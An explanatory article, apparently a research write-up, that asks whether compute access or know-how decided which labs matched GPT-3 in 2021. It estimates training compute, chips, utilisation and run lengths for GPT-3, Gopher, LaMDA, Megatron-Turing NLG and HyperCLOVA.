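# Was access to compute what decided which labs matched GPT-3 in 2021?

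## What did it take to train GPT-3, and what counts as matching it?

GPT-3 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI published in May 2020. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Once it does this well, it can answer questions, translate or summarise by continuing whatever a user types. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier model of its kind and could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its input, without further training.

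OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 over the internet but did not release the model itself, so anyone who wanted their own had to train it from scratch. About a dozen organisations did something close to that over the next two years. In a 2022 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier searched for such models up to 1 September 2022 and found 13 that met his definition, from developers in Britain, China, France, Israel, South Korea and the United States.

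The organisations that matched GPT-3 in 2021 may have been the ones that could get enough chips, or the ones that knew how to use them. The difference matters to any developer that keeps its research secret to slow its rivals, because secrecy works much better against a rival that lacks knowledge than against one that lacks hardware. Weighing the two explanations requires knowing what resources GPT-3's training run used.

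### Parameters, tokens and compute

A neural network turns its input into a prediction through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in these calculations are the network's parameters, and training changes them repeatedly to improve the predictions. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) during training, most of them from a filtered scrape of the web. Training compute is the total arithmetic in the run, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

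A simple rule connects these quantities:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper from four months before GPT-3, derives the formula. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The network then runs backwards to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. The sum is 6N per token, and multiplying by D gives C.

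The rule is an approximation. Brown and colleagues leave out the attention operation, which relates each token to the ones before it, because it typically accounts for less than 10% of the total compute in models like these. Researchers still use the rule, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls it the common approximation.

Training GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15e23, FLOP (315 followed by 21 zeros). Brown and colleagues use the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters and get 3.14e23. They also express this as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in 24 hours at a million billion operations a second. GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, needed only tens of petaflop/s-days.

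### From compute to chips and days

Language models train on accelerators, chips whose design suits the arithmetic of neural networks. In 2020 these were mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia or Google's own TPUs. The length of a run follows from the compute it needs and the chips available:

days = C / (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

The last number is the seconds in a day. Peak speed is the manufacturer's specified theoretical maximum. This is 125 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second for Nvidia's V100, the chip OpenAI used, and 312 for its successor, the A100. Utilisation is the share of that maximum a real run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend part of their time fetching numbers from memory or waiting for results from other chips.

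A single V100 at full speed would need about 80 years to train GPT-3. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimate that it would realistically take 288 years, which implies a utilisation of about 28%. The table gives the formula's results for larger sets of chips, at utilisations from poor to very good.

| Chips | Days at 20% utilisation | Days at 30% | Days at 45% |
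|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 V100s | 146 | 97 | 65 |
| 10,000 V100s | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| 100 A100s | 584 | 390 | 260 |
| 1,000 A100s | 58 | 39 | 26 |

A group would have needed about a year to train its own GPT-3 on a hundred A100s, already an expensive collection, or about six weeks on a thousand.

Narayanan and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, provide a check on these numbers. They ran training steps on 1,024 A100s, measured 140 teraFLOP per second on each chip, and calculated that a full GPT-3 run would take 34 days. This extrapolation doesn't allow for crashes and restarts. They describe speeds of this order as about 45% of the A100's peak, yet the table gives 26 days for 1,000 A100s at that utilisation. The estimates differ because Narayanan and colleagues count repeated work as useful. To save memory, their software discards intermediate results and reruns the forward pass to recover them,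 which raises the work from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. The same run has a utilisation of about 34% if one counts only the 6ND operations that the model needs. Developers follow different conventions, so their published percentages can be compared only after this kind of adjustment.

### Why the chips need a fast network

The formula treats a thousand chips as if they were one chip a thousand times as fast. Getting close to that speed is hard, and the first obstacle is memory. At two bytes each, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes. A V100 holds at most 32 gigabytes and the largest A100 holds 80, so the parameters alone would fill 11 V100s. Training also needs room for the pending corrections to each parameter and for intermediate results. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model of this size as too large even for a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s.

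So engineers have to split the model across chips, and they do this in two ways at once. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips, which must then pool their partial results twice per layer on the forward pass and twice on the backward pass. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, and each group passes its output to the next. Brown and colleagues used both for GPT-3, dividing the model to minimise the data moving between servers.

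Tensor parallelism produces far more traffic than pipeline parallelism. Suppose GPT-3's 96 layers are split into 12 pipeline stages of eight layers each, and each stage is spread over eight chips. By the formulas in Narayanan and colleagues, each chip then exchanges about 28 times as much data for the splits within its layers as it would to pass a full copy of the results from one stage to the next. That is why they keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where Nvidia's own links between chips are fastest, and run the pipeline between servers.

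The pipeline also leaves stages idle during each batch. At the start, the last stage waits for the first pieces of work to reach it. The backward calculation then runs from the last stage to the first, so the last stage finishes early and waits while the first is still working. With p stages and m pieces of work in the batch, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the ideal computing time.

To use more chips than one copy of the model occupies, engineers add data parallelism, in which several complete copies train on different text and average their corrections after each batch. This adds network traffic and leaves each pipeline with less work per batch, so its chips are idle for a larger share of the time. For example, the 12-stage arrangement above occupies 96 chips. If a batch has 1,536 passages of text, 384 chips can run four copies of the model with 384 passages each, and the idle time is about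 3%. On 1,536 chips, there are 16 copies with 96 passages each, and the idle time is about 11%. A better schedule can reduce the idle time, but only by sending more data between stages. Adding chips therefore brings diminishing returns unless the network and software also improve.

Narayanan and colleagues measured an effective 13 terabytes per second of network traffic for the averaging step alone when running a larger model, with a trillion parameters, on 3,072 A100s. They warn that slower links between servers would hinder such runs. *MegaScale* (2024), which covers training a 175-billion-parameter model on up to 12,288 GPUs, still identifies communication as the major bottleneck despite better hardware.

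A thousand GPUs spread across a cloud provider's data centres therefore cannot replace a thousand in one fast cluster. Here, "compute access" means the practical ability to run thousands of chips together for weeks, whether a developer owns, rents or is given them.

### OpenAI's cluster and the cost of the run

OpenAI got its computing power from Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in it in 2019, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020). On 19 May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer in Azure, its cloud service, built with OpenAI and for OpenAI's exclusive use. The machine had more than 285,000 CPU cores, 10,000 GPUs and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. The servers Narayanan and colleagues used for their tests a year later each had four times that bandwidth.

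Microsoft also claimed that the machine would rank among the five most powerful in the world, based on the company's own comparison with the TOP500, the standard list of supercomputers. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It’s Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI* noted that the machine had no official ranking, and that Microsoft had designed and deployed it in only six months.

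Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft said that GPT-3 trained on 10,000 V100s, though later accounts often do. Microsoft announced a machine with 10,000 GPUs, but didn't mention GPT-3 or say which model of GPU the machine used. Brown and colleagues wrote that they trained all their models on V100s, on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft", without naming the cluster or saying how large the part was. It was probably the same machine, since Microsoft had built it for this kind of work and the announcement and the paper came out in the same month. But OpenAI must have finished training some time before the paper appeared, so the machine would have to have been running well before Microsoft announced it. Even if it was the same machine, 10,000 is only the maximum number of GPUs the run could have used. At 28% utilisation, the whole machine would have trained GPT-3 in about ten days,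 and a tenth of the machine would have taken about three and a half months.

Cottier's best guess is that the final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $33 million. That width is reasonable given how little OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed. The 288 years on one V100 come to about 2.5 million chip-hours, so $12 million works out to nearly $5 per chip-hour, and $5 million to about $2. Cottier notes that in 2022 Google rented out A100s at just under $3 an hour and V100s at a similar price. By comparison, his central figure looks a little high, unless OpenAI got less out of its chips than assumed in the 288-year figure or paid more for them. Public rental prices also don't show what Microsoft charged OpenAI, in which it had just invested.

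The final run is also only part of the cost. Developers first train smaller models, test settings and lose some runs to failures. Cottier assumes that the total is about three times the cost of the final run, with a range of two to five, which would put GPT-3 at about $36 million for computing alone. Both the multiplier and the estimate for the final run are rough, but cost did constrain OpenAI. Brown and colleagues reported that a bug had left some passages from the test sets in GPT-3's training data, and that retraining the model was not feasible because of the cost. The price fell to about a seventh of the original by 2022 on Cottier's figures, too late to help a rival that wanted to catch up in 2020.

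### What a rival might lack

A rival with the money could still have failed. Cottier guesses that thousands of companies and most states could have afforded a training run on this scale, but very few produced a model. Some never tried, and those that did needed compute access, algorithmic insight and engineering know-how, each of which affects a different part of the formula for training time.

Access to compute determines how many chips a lab can use and for how many days. Money helps a lab get that access but does not guarantee it, because the chips have to be available at the same time, for weeks, on a fast enough network.

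Algorithmic insight is knowledge of which model, data and training method give more capability for the same compute, so it lowers the C that a given result requires. The main insight behind GPT-3 was that scale itself improves performance. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as parameters, data and compute grow together, while details such as depth and width matter little. They also concluded that most extra compute should go into a larger model rather than more text. OpenAI followed this advice and trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

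The advice later turned out to be wasteful. Using scaling laws that Google's sister company DeepMind published in March 2022, Cottier calculated that a model of about 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, should match GPT-3's prediction error with 1.05e23 FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used. An insight of that kind helps as much as tripling the number of chips. However, two models with equal prediction error can perform differently on particular tasks.

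OpenAI published most of its method for training GPT-3 in May 2020, so competent rivals could read it and see that it worked. Brown and colleagues describe their approach as a fairly straightforward scaling up of GPT-2, whose design they kept with one change to the attention layers. They listed the number and width of the layers, the batch sizes and learning rates, the proportions of the data mix, and the method they used to filter the web text.

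The paper has much less on engineering know-how, the skill needed to make a very large run work at all. This includes dividing the model over the chips, keeping them busy and recovering when something breaks, and it enters the formula mainly through utilisation. Brown and colleagues cover the division of the model in a few sentences, but their list of contributions suggests it took a lot of labour. They credit seven people with building the models, the training infrastructure and the methods of splitting a model over many chips, and six others with tuning OpenAI's clusters for the largest models. That is 13 of the 31 authors, not counting those who wrote fast low-level code for the GPUs or worked on earlier versions of the software.

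A team that chose the wrong way to divide training among its chips could get only about a third of the use out of a large cluster. Narayanan and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train a GPT-3-sized model on 1,536 A100s with two different methods. Their own combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism would take 23 days, while ZeRO-3, which spreads the model's memory over the chips without splitting the layers or forming a pipeline, would take 74. On 384 chips the two were close, at 84 and 90 days, so quadrupling the hardware saved only 16 days under ZeRO-3. The comparison somewhat favors their own method, since they acknowledge that ZeRO-3 might scale better in combination with tensor parallelism. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), from Microsoft and Nvidia, also says that the best clusters had enough raw power for models with trillions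 of parameters, but that reaching that power took efficient ways of dividing the work over thousands of GPUs.

The categories partly overlap. A training method that avoids crashes is partly insight and partly engineering, and a company with its own cluster has usually hired people who can run it. The labs with the most chips also tended to have the most experienced engineers, which makes it harder to separate the effects of compute and engineering skill in the historical record.

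### What counts as matching GPT-3

Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is a dense network (one that uses all its parameters for every token) that predicts text from left to right and was trained with at least 1e23 FLOP of compute and enough data to roughly follow the established scaling laws. The same standard applies here, and "matching" GPT-3 means reaching that scale of training.

The threshold of 1e23 FLOP is generous. It is about a third of GPT-3's training compute, and a thousand A100s at 30% utilisation would reach it in 12 days. The front sheet of the database accompanying Cottier's study defines the category more strictly, as models whose training compute was comparable to GPT-3's or greater, and warns that the data there are incomplete. A model just above 1e23 FLOP meets the threshold but arguably doesn't fit the stricter definition.

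Compute is also an imperfect measure of a model's ability, as Cottier acknowledges, because a developer can waste any amount of it. He uses it partly because models are hard to compare directly. Developers reported results on different tests, and several of the models worked mainly in Chinese or Korean, so their scores are hard to compare with those of a model trained mostly on English.

Parameter count, which developers put in their headlines, is a worse guide because compute depends just as much on how much text a model is trained on. PanGu-α, a Chinese model from 2021, had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on so few tokens that it used only about a sixth of the compute. Parameter count is an even worse guide for sparse models, which can have a very large number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them on any one token.

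## What hardware did DeepMind, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft use?

DeepMind, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft trained three models well above the 1e23 threshold on some of the largest AI machines of the time. The table's compute figures for Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG come from the 6ND rule. The chip and day counts for Megatron-Turing NLG are estimates from speed tests on the machine that trained it.

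| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute | Chips | Length of run | Owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 5.0e23 FLOP | 4,096 TPUv3s | 38 days | Google |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 3.55e23 FLOP | 1,024 TPUv3s | 58 days | Google |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Nvidia and Microsoft | 530 billion | 8.6e23 FLOP | 2,240 to 3,360 A100s | 35 to 48 days | Nvidia |

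### Google's TPU pods

TPUs are accelerators that Google designs for its own data centres and rents out through its cloud service. A third-generation chip, the TPUv3, has a peak speed of 123 teraFLOP per second according to Google Cloud's *TPU v3*, almost the same as the V100's 125. It has two cores with 16 GiB of memory each (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte).

TPUs differ from GPUs mainly in how Google connects them. A TPUv3 pod is a grid of 1,024 chips, each linked directly to its four neighbours. Chips at each edge of the grid link to those at the opposite edge, which makes the network a 2D torus. Each link probably runs at about 650 gigabits per second. In a talk on the hardware, Norrie and Patil (2020), of Google, gave a speed of 500 gigabits per second, probably for the previous generation, and ServeTheHome's *Google TPUv3 Discussed at Hot Chips 32* (2020) reported that the links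 became 30% faster in TPUv3.

With four such links, a chip can exchange roughly 2,600 gigabits per second with its neighbours. In Selene, the Nvidia supercomputer that trained Megatron-Turing NLG, each GPU's share of the connection to other servers is 200 gigabits per second. GPUs also have very fast links, but these connect only the eight chips inside one server.

Google had these machines well before GPT-3. In May 2018, The Register's *Meet TPU 3.0* reported that Google claimed at least 100 petaFLOP per second for a pod. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (Kumar, Bittorf et al., 2019) described training benchmark models on all 1,024 of a pod's chips at once. *Exploring the limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar, Wang et al., 2020) described joining four pods into one machine of 4,096 chips for the 2020 round of the MLPerf benchmark contest and training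 four models in 16 to 28 seconds each. These models were small compared with GPT-3, but Google's engineers learned from the work how to run one training job on thousands of chips.

A single pod could have performed the 3.14e23 FLOP needed to train GPT-3 in 51 days at the utilisation Google later reported for LaMDA. Google may not have had software that efficient in 2019, but even at half that utilisation the run would have taken less than three and a half months. Google therefore had enough chips to train a model of this size about a year before OpenAI published one.

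### Gopher's training run

DeepMind, a London lab with the same parent company as Google, finished the first of the three models. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) report that they trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens in November and December 2020, about seven months after GPT-3's publication. DeepMind did not publish the results until December 2021.

The model was far too large for one chip. During training, each parameter took up two bytes for its own value and eight for two running averages that Adam, the training method, uses to work out the next correction. At 10 bytes each, 280 billion parameters need 2.5 TiB, while each core had 16 GiB. That would fill 160 cores, or 80 chips, and the chips also had to store intermediate results.

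A model of this size would normally need a pipeline on a GPU cluster, because the links between servers are too slow for splitting layers across them. Inside a pod, DeepMind could split each layer over many more chips because fast links connect them all. Rae and colleagues found that splitting the layers and averaging the corrections between copies of the model added only about 10% overhead. They concluded that a TPU run doesn't need a pipeline until it requires more than one 1,024-chip pod, which they say makes mid-sized models much simpler to train.

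Gopher outgrew a single pod, so DeepMind used four and ran a pipeline between them, since a pipeline needs little data to cross from one pod to the next. *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024), a literature review, describes this as a four-way split of the layers over four pods. In the 4,096-chip machine that Google built for the 2020 benchmarks, the links between pods were slower than the links within a pod, and the engineers designed their averaging method to send 32 times less data in the direction that crossed between pods. DeepMind may have trained Gopher on that machine or on another set of four pods.

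Pipeline overhead took up 9% of the chips' time when each batch held 6 million tokens, and roughly twice that at the start of the run, when each batch held 3 million. Recomputing discarded intermediate results took up 17%, which Rae and colleagues describe as an "immense tax" on Gopher. DeepMind recomputed the results because the chips had too little memory to keep them.

Gopher's training run lasted 920 hours, or 38 days, on 4,096 chips in Google's data centre in Georgia. Rae and colleagues' carbon estimate is consistent with all the chips running the whole time. At 283 watts per chip, with 8% extra for the building and 0.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, 4,096 chips running for 920 hours would emit 380 tonnes, the total they report. Gopher therefore used about 3.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 2.5 million V100-hours for GPT-3 by Narayanan and colleagues' estimate.

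These numbers imply a utilisation of about 30%, counting only the 6ND operations. Rae and colleagues give a higher compute figure, 6.31e23 FLOP, because they include recomputed work, and by that count utilisation was 38%. They call their figure a lower bound because it leaves out development runs and interruptions. Both percentages would be about a sixth higher if the chip's peak speed were 105 teraFLOP per second, as given in Google's 2020 benchmark paper, instead of 123.

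DeepMind also made a mistake in how it stored Gopher's parameters, which it discovered only later. To save memory, it used a two-byte format called bfloat16, which is too imprecise to record very small changes. DeepMind tried to compensate by rounding up or down at random, so that small changes would still add up over many steps. Later tests on a model with 417 million parameters showed that this did not fully work, and Rae and colleagues found that many of Gopher's parameters had gone many steps without changing. Their remedy was to keep a four-byte copy of each parameter for the updates, which takes only slightly more memory if each chip stores a share of the copies. They could not repeat the run because of the cost. DeepMind therefore had enough chips to train a model larger than GPT-3 but did not yet know how to avoid this problem, which made Gopher somewhat worse but did not prevent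 DeepMind from training it.

### How Gopher compared with earlier models

Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on 152 tasks, 124 of which had published results from other language models. Gopher beat the best earlier result on about 81% of those 124. It improved most in reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less in logic and mathematics.

The results were closer on some standard tests also used to evaluate GPT-3. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* collects scores for all three models on four of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with no examples in the input.

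| Test | What the model must do | GPT-3 | Gopher | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 74.5 | 76.6 |
| Winogrande | Decide what a pronoun refers to | 70.2 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation | 78.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| PiQA | Answer questions about everyday physics | 81.0 | 81.8 | 82.0 |

GPT-3 and Gopher have almost exactly the same average on these four tests, even though Gopher used 1.6 times the compute. On RACE-h, a set of questions from English exams, Gopher scored 71.6 and GPT-3 only 46.8, but DeepMind used a different prompt format for that test, which may explain part of the gap. The evidence suggests that Gopher at least matched GPT-3 and was clearly ahead in some areas but not others.

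### LaMDA

Google trained LaMDA, a conversational model, on a single pod. The largest version has 137 billion parameters. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) started with a base model that predicts the next token, as GPT-3 does, then adjusted it for dialogue using a small set of human-labelled examples. They note that the base model can serve as a general language model.

The base model took 57.7 days to train on 1,024 TPUv3 chips, at a utilisation of 56.5%. Thoppilan and colleagues multiply these numbers by the chip's peak speed and get 3.55e23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 used. They once describe 123 teraFLOP per second as the speed they achieved, but that is the chip's peak speed, and the actual speed was about 70 teraFLOP per second.

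*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives a much higher figure for the same model, 5.54e23 FLOP, based on 674 billion training tokens. One pod would have needed an implausible 88% utilisation to do that much work in 57.7 days. The lower figure implies about 430 billion tokens and fits the hardware better.

By these figures, Google got nearly twice as much computation from each chip-hour with LaMDA as DeepMind did with Gopher. Some of the difference may come from how the computation was counted. If the 56.5% includes recomputed work, as Narayanan and colleagues' 45% did, the comparable figure is about 42%, and training LaMDA took only 2.7e23 FLOP, which is still well above the threshold. LaMDA was also half Gopher's size and fitted on one pod, so Google avoided the overhead of a pipeline between pods. Google later trained PaLM on two next-generation pods, also without a pipeline.

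### Selene

Nvidia built its own supercomputer, Selene, from its own GPUs. The machine's entry in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking, *Selene*, lists Nvidia as the site and 2020 as the year of installation. Selene ranked seventh in June 2020 and fifth that November, after Nvidia had doubled its size. Its top-five place was official, whereas Microsoft had only claimed one for OpenAI's machine in Azure.

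The enlarged Selene had 560 DGX A100 servers with eight GPUs each, or 4,480 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Their combined peak training speed was 1.4 exaFLOP (1.4 billion billion operations) per second. OpenAI's 10,000 GPUs would have had a peak of 1.25 exaFLOP per second if they were all V100s. TOP500 lists a much lower speed for Selene, 63 petaFLOP per second, because its test requires more precise and therefore slower arithmetic than training does.

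Each Selene server has eight network connections of 200 gigabits per second for traffic between chips, and two more for storage. A hierarchy of 850 switches connects the servers, in a layout designed for the averaging step of data parallelism. A TPU pod instead carries traffic between chips over direct links between neighbours.

### Training Megatron-Turing NLG

Nvidia and Microsoft used Nvidia's Selene supercomputer to train Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. Their training software combined Nvidia's Megatron-LM with Microsoft's DeepSpeed, and the code for both was already public. Training on 270 billion tokens took an estimated 8.6e23 FLOP by the 6ND rule (six times parameters times tokens), 2.7 times GPT-3's compute.

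The developers stored 20 bytes per parameter, twice as many as DeepMind, partly because they kept the more precise copies that Gopher lacked. The total was over 10 terabytes. Even with most intermediate results discarded and recomputed, the rest would have taken another 16.9 terabytes if the chips had processed a whole batch of 1,920 passages at once. Processing them one at a time cuts this to 8.8 gigabytes.

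One copy of the model occupied 280 GPUs. The developers split each layer across the eight GPUs of a single server and divided the 105 layers into 35 pipeline stages of three layers, with one server for each stage. Keeping the splits within a layer inside one server follows a rule from Narayanan and colleagues. DeepMind needed only four pipeline stages for Gopher, mainly because the fast links in a pod reach many more chips than those in a server.

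Nvidia and Microsoft measured the time for one training step on three shares of Selene. In the table, the idle time comes from the formula (p − 1)/m, assuming each piece of work is one passage. The days are the time needed to train on all 270 billion tokens.

| Servers | GPUs | Copies of the model | Seconds per step | Idle time, relative to ideal computing time | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 2,240 | 8 | 60.1 | 14% | 48 |
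| 350 | 2,800 | 10 | 50.2 | 18% | 40 |
| 420 | 3,360 | 12 | 44.4 | 21% | 35 |

Each training step covers 1,920 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 3.93 million tokens, so 270 billion tokens take about 68,700 steps. At 44.4 seconds per step, the estimated training time is 3.05 million seconds, or just over 35 days.

This estimate is calculated from a speed test, and the actual run may have used fewer servers. It leaves out crashes and restarts, as well as the start of training, when the developers used batches as small as 32 passages and gradually raised the size. Small batches leave a long pipeline mostly idle, but this phase covered only the first 12 billion tokens, less than 5% of the total, so restarts probably matter more.

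Using 420 servers instead of 280, a 50% increase, makes each step 35% faster. The speed per GPU falls from 126 to 113 teraFLOP per second, or from 40% to 36% of the A100's peak. Nvidia and Microsoft evidently count recomputed work in these figures. If only the 6ND operations are counted, utilisation is 30% on 280 servers and 27% on 420, close to Gopher's 30%, even though DeepMind used different chips and networks and divided its model differently.

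The developers took some of the knowledge for the run from OpenAI's publications. They had to choose a learning rate, which controls the size of the corrections made to the model during training. Training at this scale can become unstable if the corrections are too large, and a team cannot try many settings on a run that takes a month on thousands of GPUs. The developers therefore plotted the learning rates that Brown and colleagues had published for GPT-3 and its smaller versions against model size, and extended the trend to 530 billion parameters. Much of their training text came from the Pile, a public dataset. Both the learning rates and the dataset were publicly available, but very few organisations had a machine like Selene.

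### Azure's A100 clusters

Microsoft had its own A100 clusters in Azure, but Megatron-Turing NLG trained on Selene instead, according to Microsoft and Nvidia's joint announcement, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*. The announcement adds that Microsoft uses "a similar reference architecture" for its NDv4 cloud supercomputers.

Azure rented these machines to customers, so others could also use hardware of Selene's type. Hugo Affaticati and Jon Shelley of Microsoft later ran a speed test on Azure with a 530-billion-parameter model. Going from 105 to 175 virtual machines, each with eight A100 GPUs (1,400 in the larger test), cut the time per step from 88.2 to about 55.7 seconds, which is 95% of a perfectly proportional speed-up. This suggests that Azure's network could handle a job of this kind, although a speed test avoids the failures that can occur during a run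 of several weeks. The step times are not comparable with Selene's because the batch settings differ.

Renting would have been expensive, but a large company could have afforded it. The estimates for Selene range from 2.6 to 2.8 million GPU-hours. At just under $3 per A100-hour, the price Cottier noted for 2022, the final run would have cost about $8 million, not counting test runs or failures. The provider would also have had to set aside two or three thousand connected GPUs for more than a month.

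### Who owned the chips

None of these developers had to find such a provider. Google designed the TPUs and ran the data centres that housed them, and DeepMind belonged to the same parent company. Nvidia owned Selene and made its GPUs. Microsoft used Selene as Nvidia's partner, but it also had enough A100s in Azure to rent them out.

The same companies employed people who had already spent years working with such machines. Google's engineers had run benchmarks on whole pods in 2019 and on four joined pods in 2020. Mohammad Shoeybi, one of the Nvidia researchers behind the GPU tests of Narayanan and colleagues, also worked on Megatron-Turing NLG. The developers of all three models had both chips and skill, so these cases cannot show which mattered more. But each run depended on thousands of chips that the developer, its partner or its parent company already owned.

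## What hardware did the Korean and Chinese developers use?

Between April and December 2021, developers in South Korea and China announced four dense language models with more parameters than GPT-3. They disclosed less about their training runs than DeepMind or Nvidia did. The table shows what is known, with compute calculated with the 6ND rule. HyperCLOVA has two rows because Naver, its developer, described how it trained an 82-billion-parameter version but not how it trained the largest one. The table leaves out sparse models such as China's Wu Dao 2.0.

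| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA (mid-sized) | Naver | 82 billion | 300 billion | 1.5e23 FLOP | 1,024 A100s |
| HyperCLOVA (largest) | Naver | 204 billion | Not disclosed | 5.4e22 to 6.9e23 FLOP | Not disclosed, probably the same machine |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory | 207 billion | About 43 billion | About 5e22 FLOP | 2,048 Ascend 910s, later 1,024 |
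| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 246 billion | 180 billion | 2.65e23 FLOP | 2,128 GPUs of an unnamed type |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Up to 1,920 Ascend 910s, plus V100s |

### Naver's supercomputer

Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, began operating a supercomputer in October 2020, five months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Naver built it to train very large language models for Korean and Japanese, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Builds Supercomputer... Strengthening AI Technology Competitiveness*. It did so partly to stay independent. Kang reported in *Naver Takes a Step Closer to Securing AI Sovereignty* that Naver expected its services to become dependent on global companies unless it researched the most important AI technologies itself.

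GPT-3 was also poorly suited to Korean users. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that Korean made up less than 0.02% of the characters in GPT-3's training text. Naver had plenty of Korean text from its own services and outside sources, and it assembled a dataset of 561 billion tokens for HyperCLOVA, nearly half of them from blogs.

Naver announced HyperCLOVA, with 204 billion parameters, on 25 May 2021 and gave its supercomputer's capacity as 700 petaFLOP per second. In a later notice, Naver identified the machine as an Nvidia DGX SuperPOD, a cluster that Nvidia sells as a complete design, including the servers and the network between them. Nvidia used the same design for Selene. Naver therefore did not have to work out how to connect a thousand GPUs itself.

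The capacity of 700 petaFLOP per second could mean about 2,240 A100s or about 1,120. The higher count assumes the chip's normal peak of 312 teraFLOP per second. The lower count assumes twice that speed, which Nvidia advertises for a shortcut that skips zeros, though developers don't normally use it to train language models. That count is closer to the 1,024 A100s, in 128 servers, that Kim and colleagues describe. The supercomputer ranking TOP500 first listed a Naver machine, Sejong, in November 2023. Sejong's core count corresponds to 280 servers, or 2,240 A100s. Naver may have doubled the 2020 machine by then, or Sejong may be a different one.

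### Training HyperCLOVA

Kim and colleagues cover eight versions of HyperCLOVA, from 137 million to 82 billion parameters. They report that the largest of these took 13.4 days to train on 150 billion tokens. This is enough to work out how fast the chips ran:

6 × 82 billion × 150 billion = 7.38e22 FLOP

13.4 days × 86,400 = 1.16 million seconds

7.38e22 / (1,024 × 1.16 million) = 62 teraFLOP per second per chip

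That is 20% of the A100's peak. At this speed, Naver's 1,024 chips would have needed about 57 days to perform the 3.15e23 FLOP of GPT-3's training, compared with the 34 days that Narayanan and colleagues estimated for the same number of A100s.

The 20% may understate how well Naver used its chips. If its software discarded intermediate results and recomputed them, the chips were working at about 27% of their peak. Kim and colleagues also don't say that the 82-billion-parameter model was trained on all 1,024 chips. They mention that not all their models had finished training at the same point, so Naver may have trained several at once and given each only part of the machine. In that case, the utilisation would have been higher and the whole machine could have trained GPT-3 in less than 57 days.

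Naver also continued training the 82-billion-parameter model to 300 billion tokens and offered that version to its product designers. This brought its total training compute to 1.48e23 FLOP, above the 1e23 threshold. So whatever happened with the larger model, Naver had a GPT-3-like model by September 2021, when Kim and colleagues published their paper.

Much of the know-how for this model came from abroad. Kim and colleagues used the same architecture as GPT-3, chose sizes that filled the gap between OpenAI's versions with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and based their training code on Nvidia's public Megatron-LM. According to Naver, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described Naver as one of the first users of Nvidia's framework for training large language models.

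Naver's own contribution was mainly in handling Korean. Korean attaches particles and endings to its nouns and verbs, and GPT-3's method of cutting text into tokens ignores the boundaries between these parts. Kim and colleagues first separated the parts with their own software and then applied GPT-3's method. In a test on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the score for sorting news headlines by topic from 48 to 59. Most of the other tests showed smaller gains, and translation from Korean into English got slightly worse.

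### How much compute did the largest HyperCLOVA use?

Estimates of the training compute for the 204-billion-parameter model range from 5.4e22 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-3's, to about 6.9e23 FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's.

The high estimate assumes that the model trained on the whole dataset. In March 2022, Naver said that HyperCLOVA "was trained using over 560 billion tokens", and 6 × 204 billion × 560 billion is 6.9e23. But 560 billion is also the size of the dataset, and Kim and colleagues sampled their training text from it at random. The 82-billion-parameter model trained on at most 300 billion tokens, so Naver may have meant the text it had collected rather than the amount each model processed.

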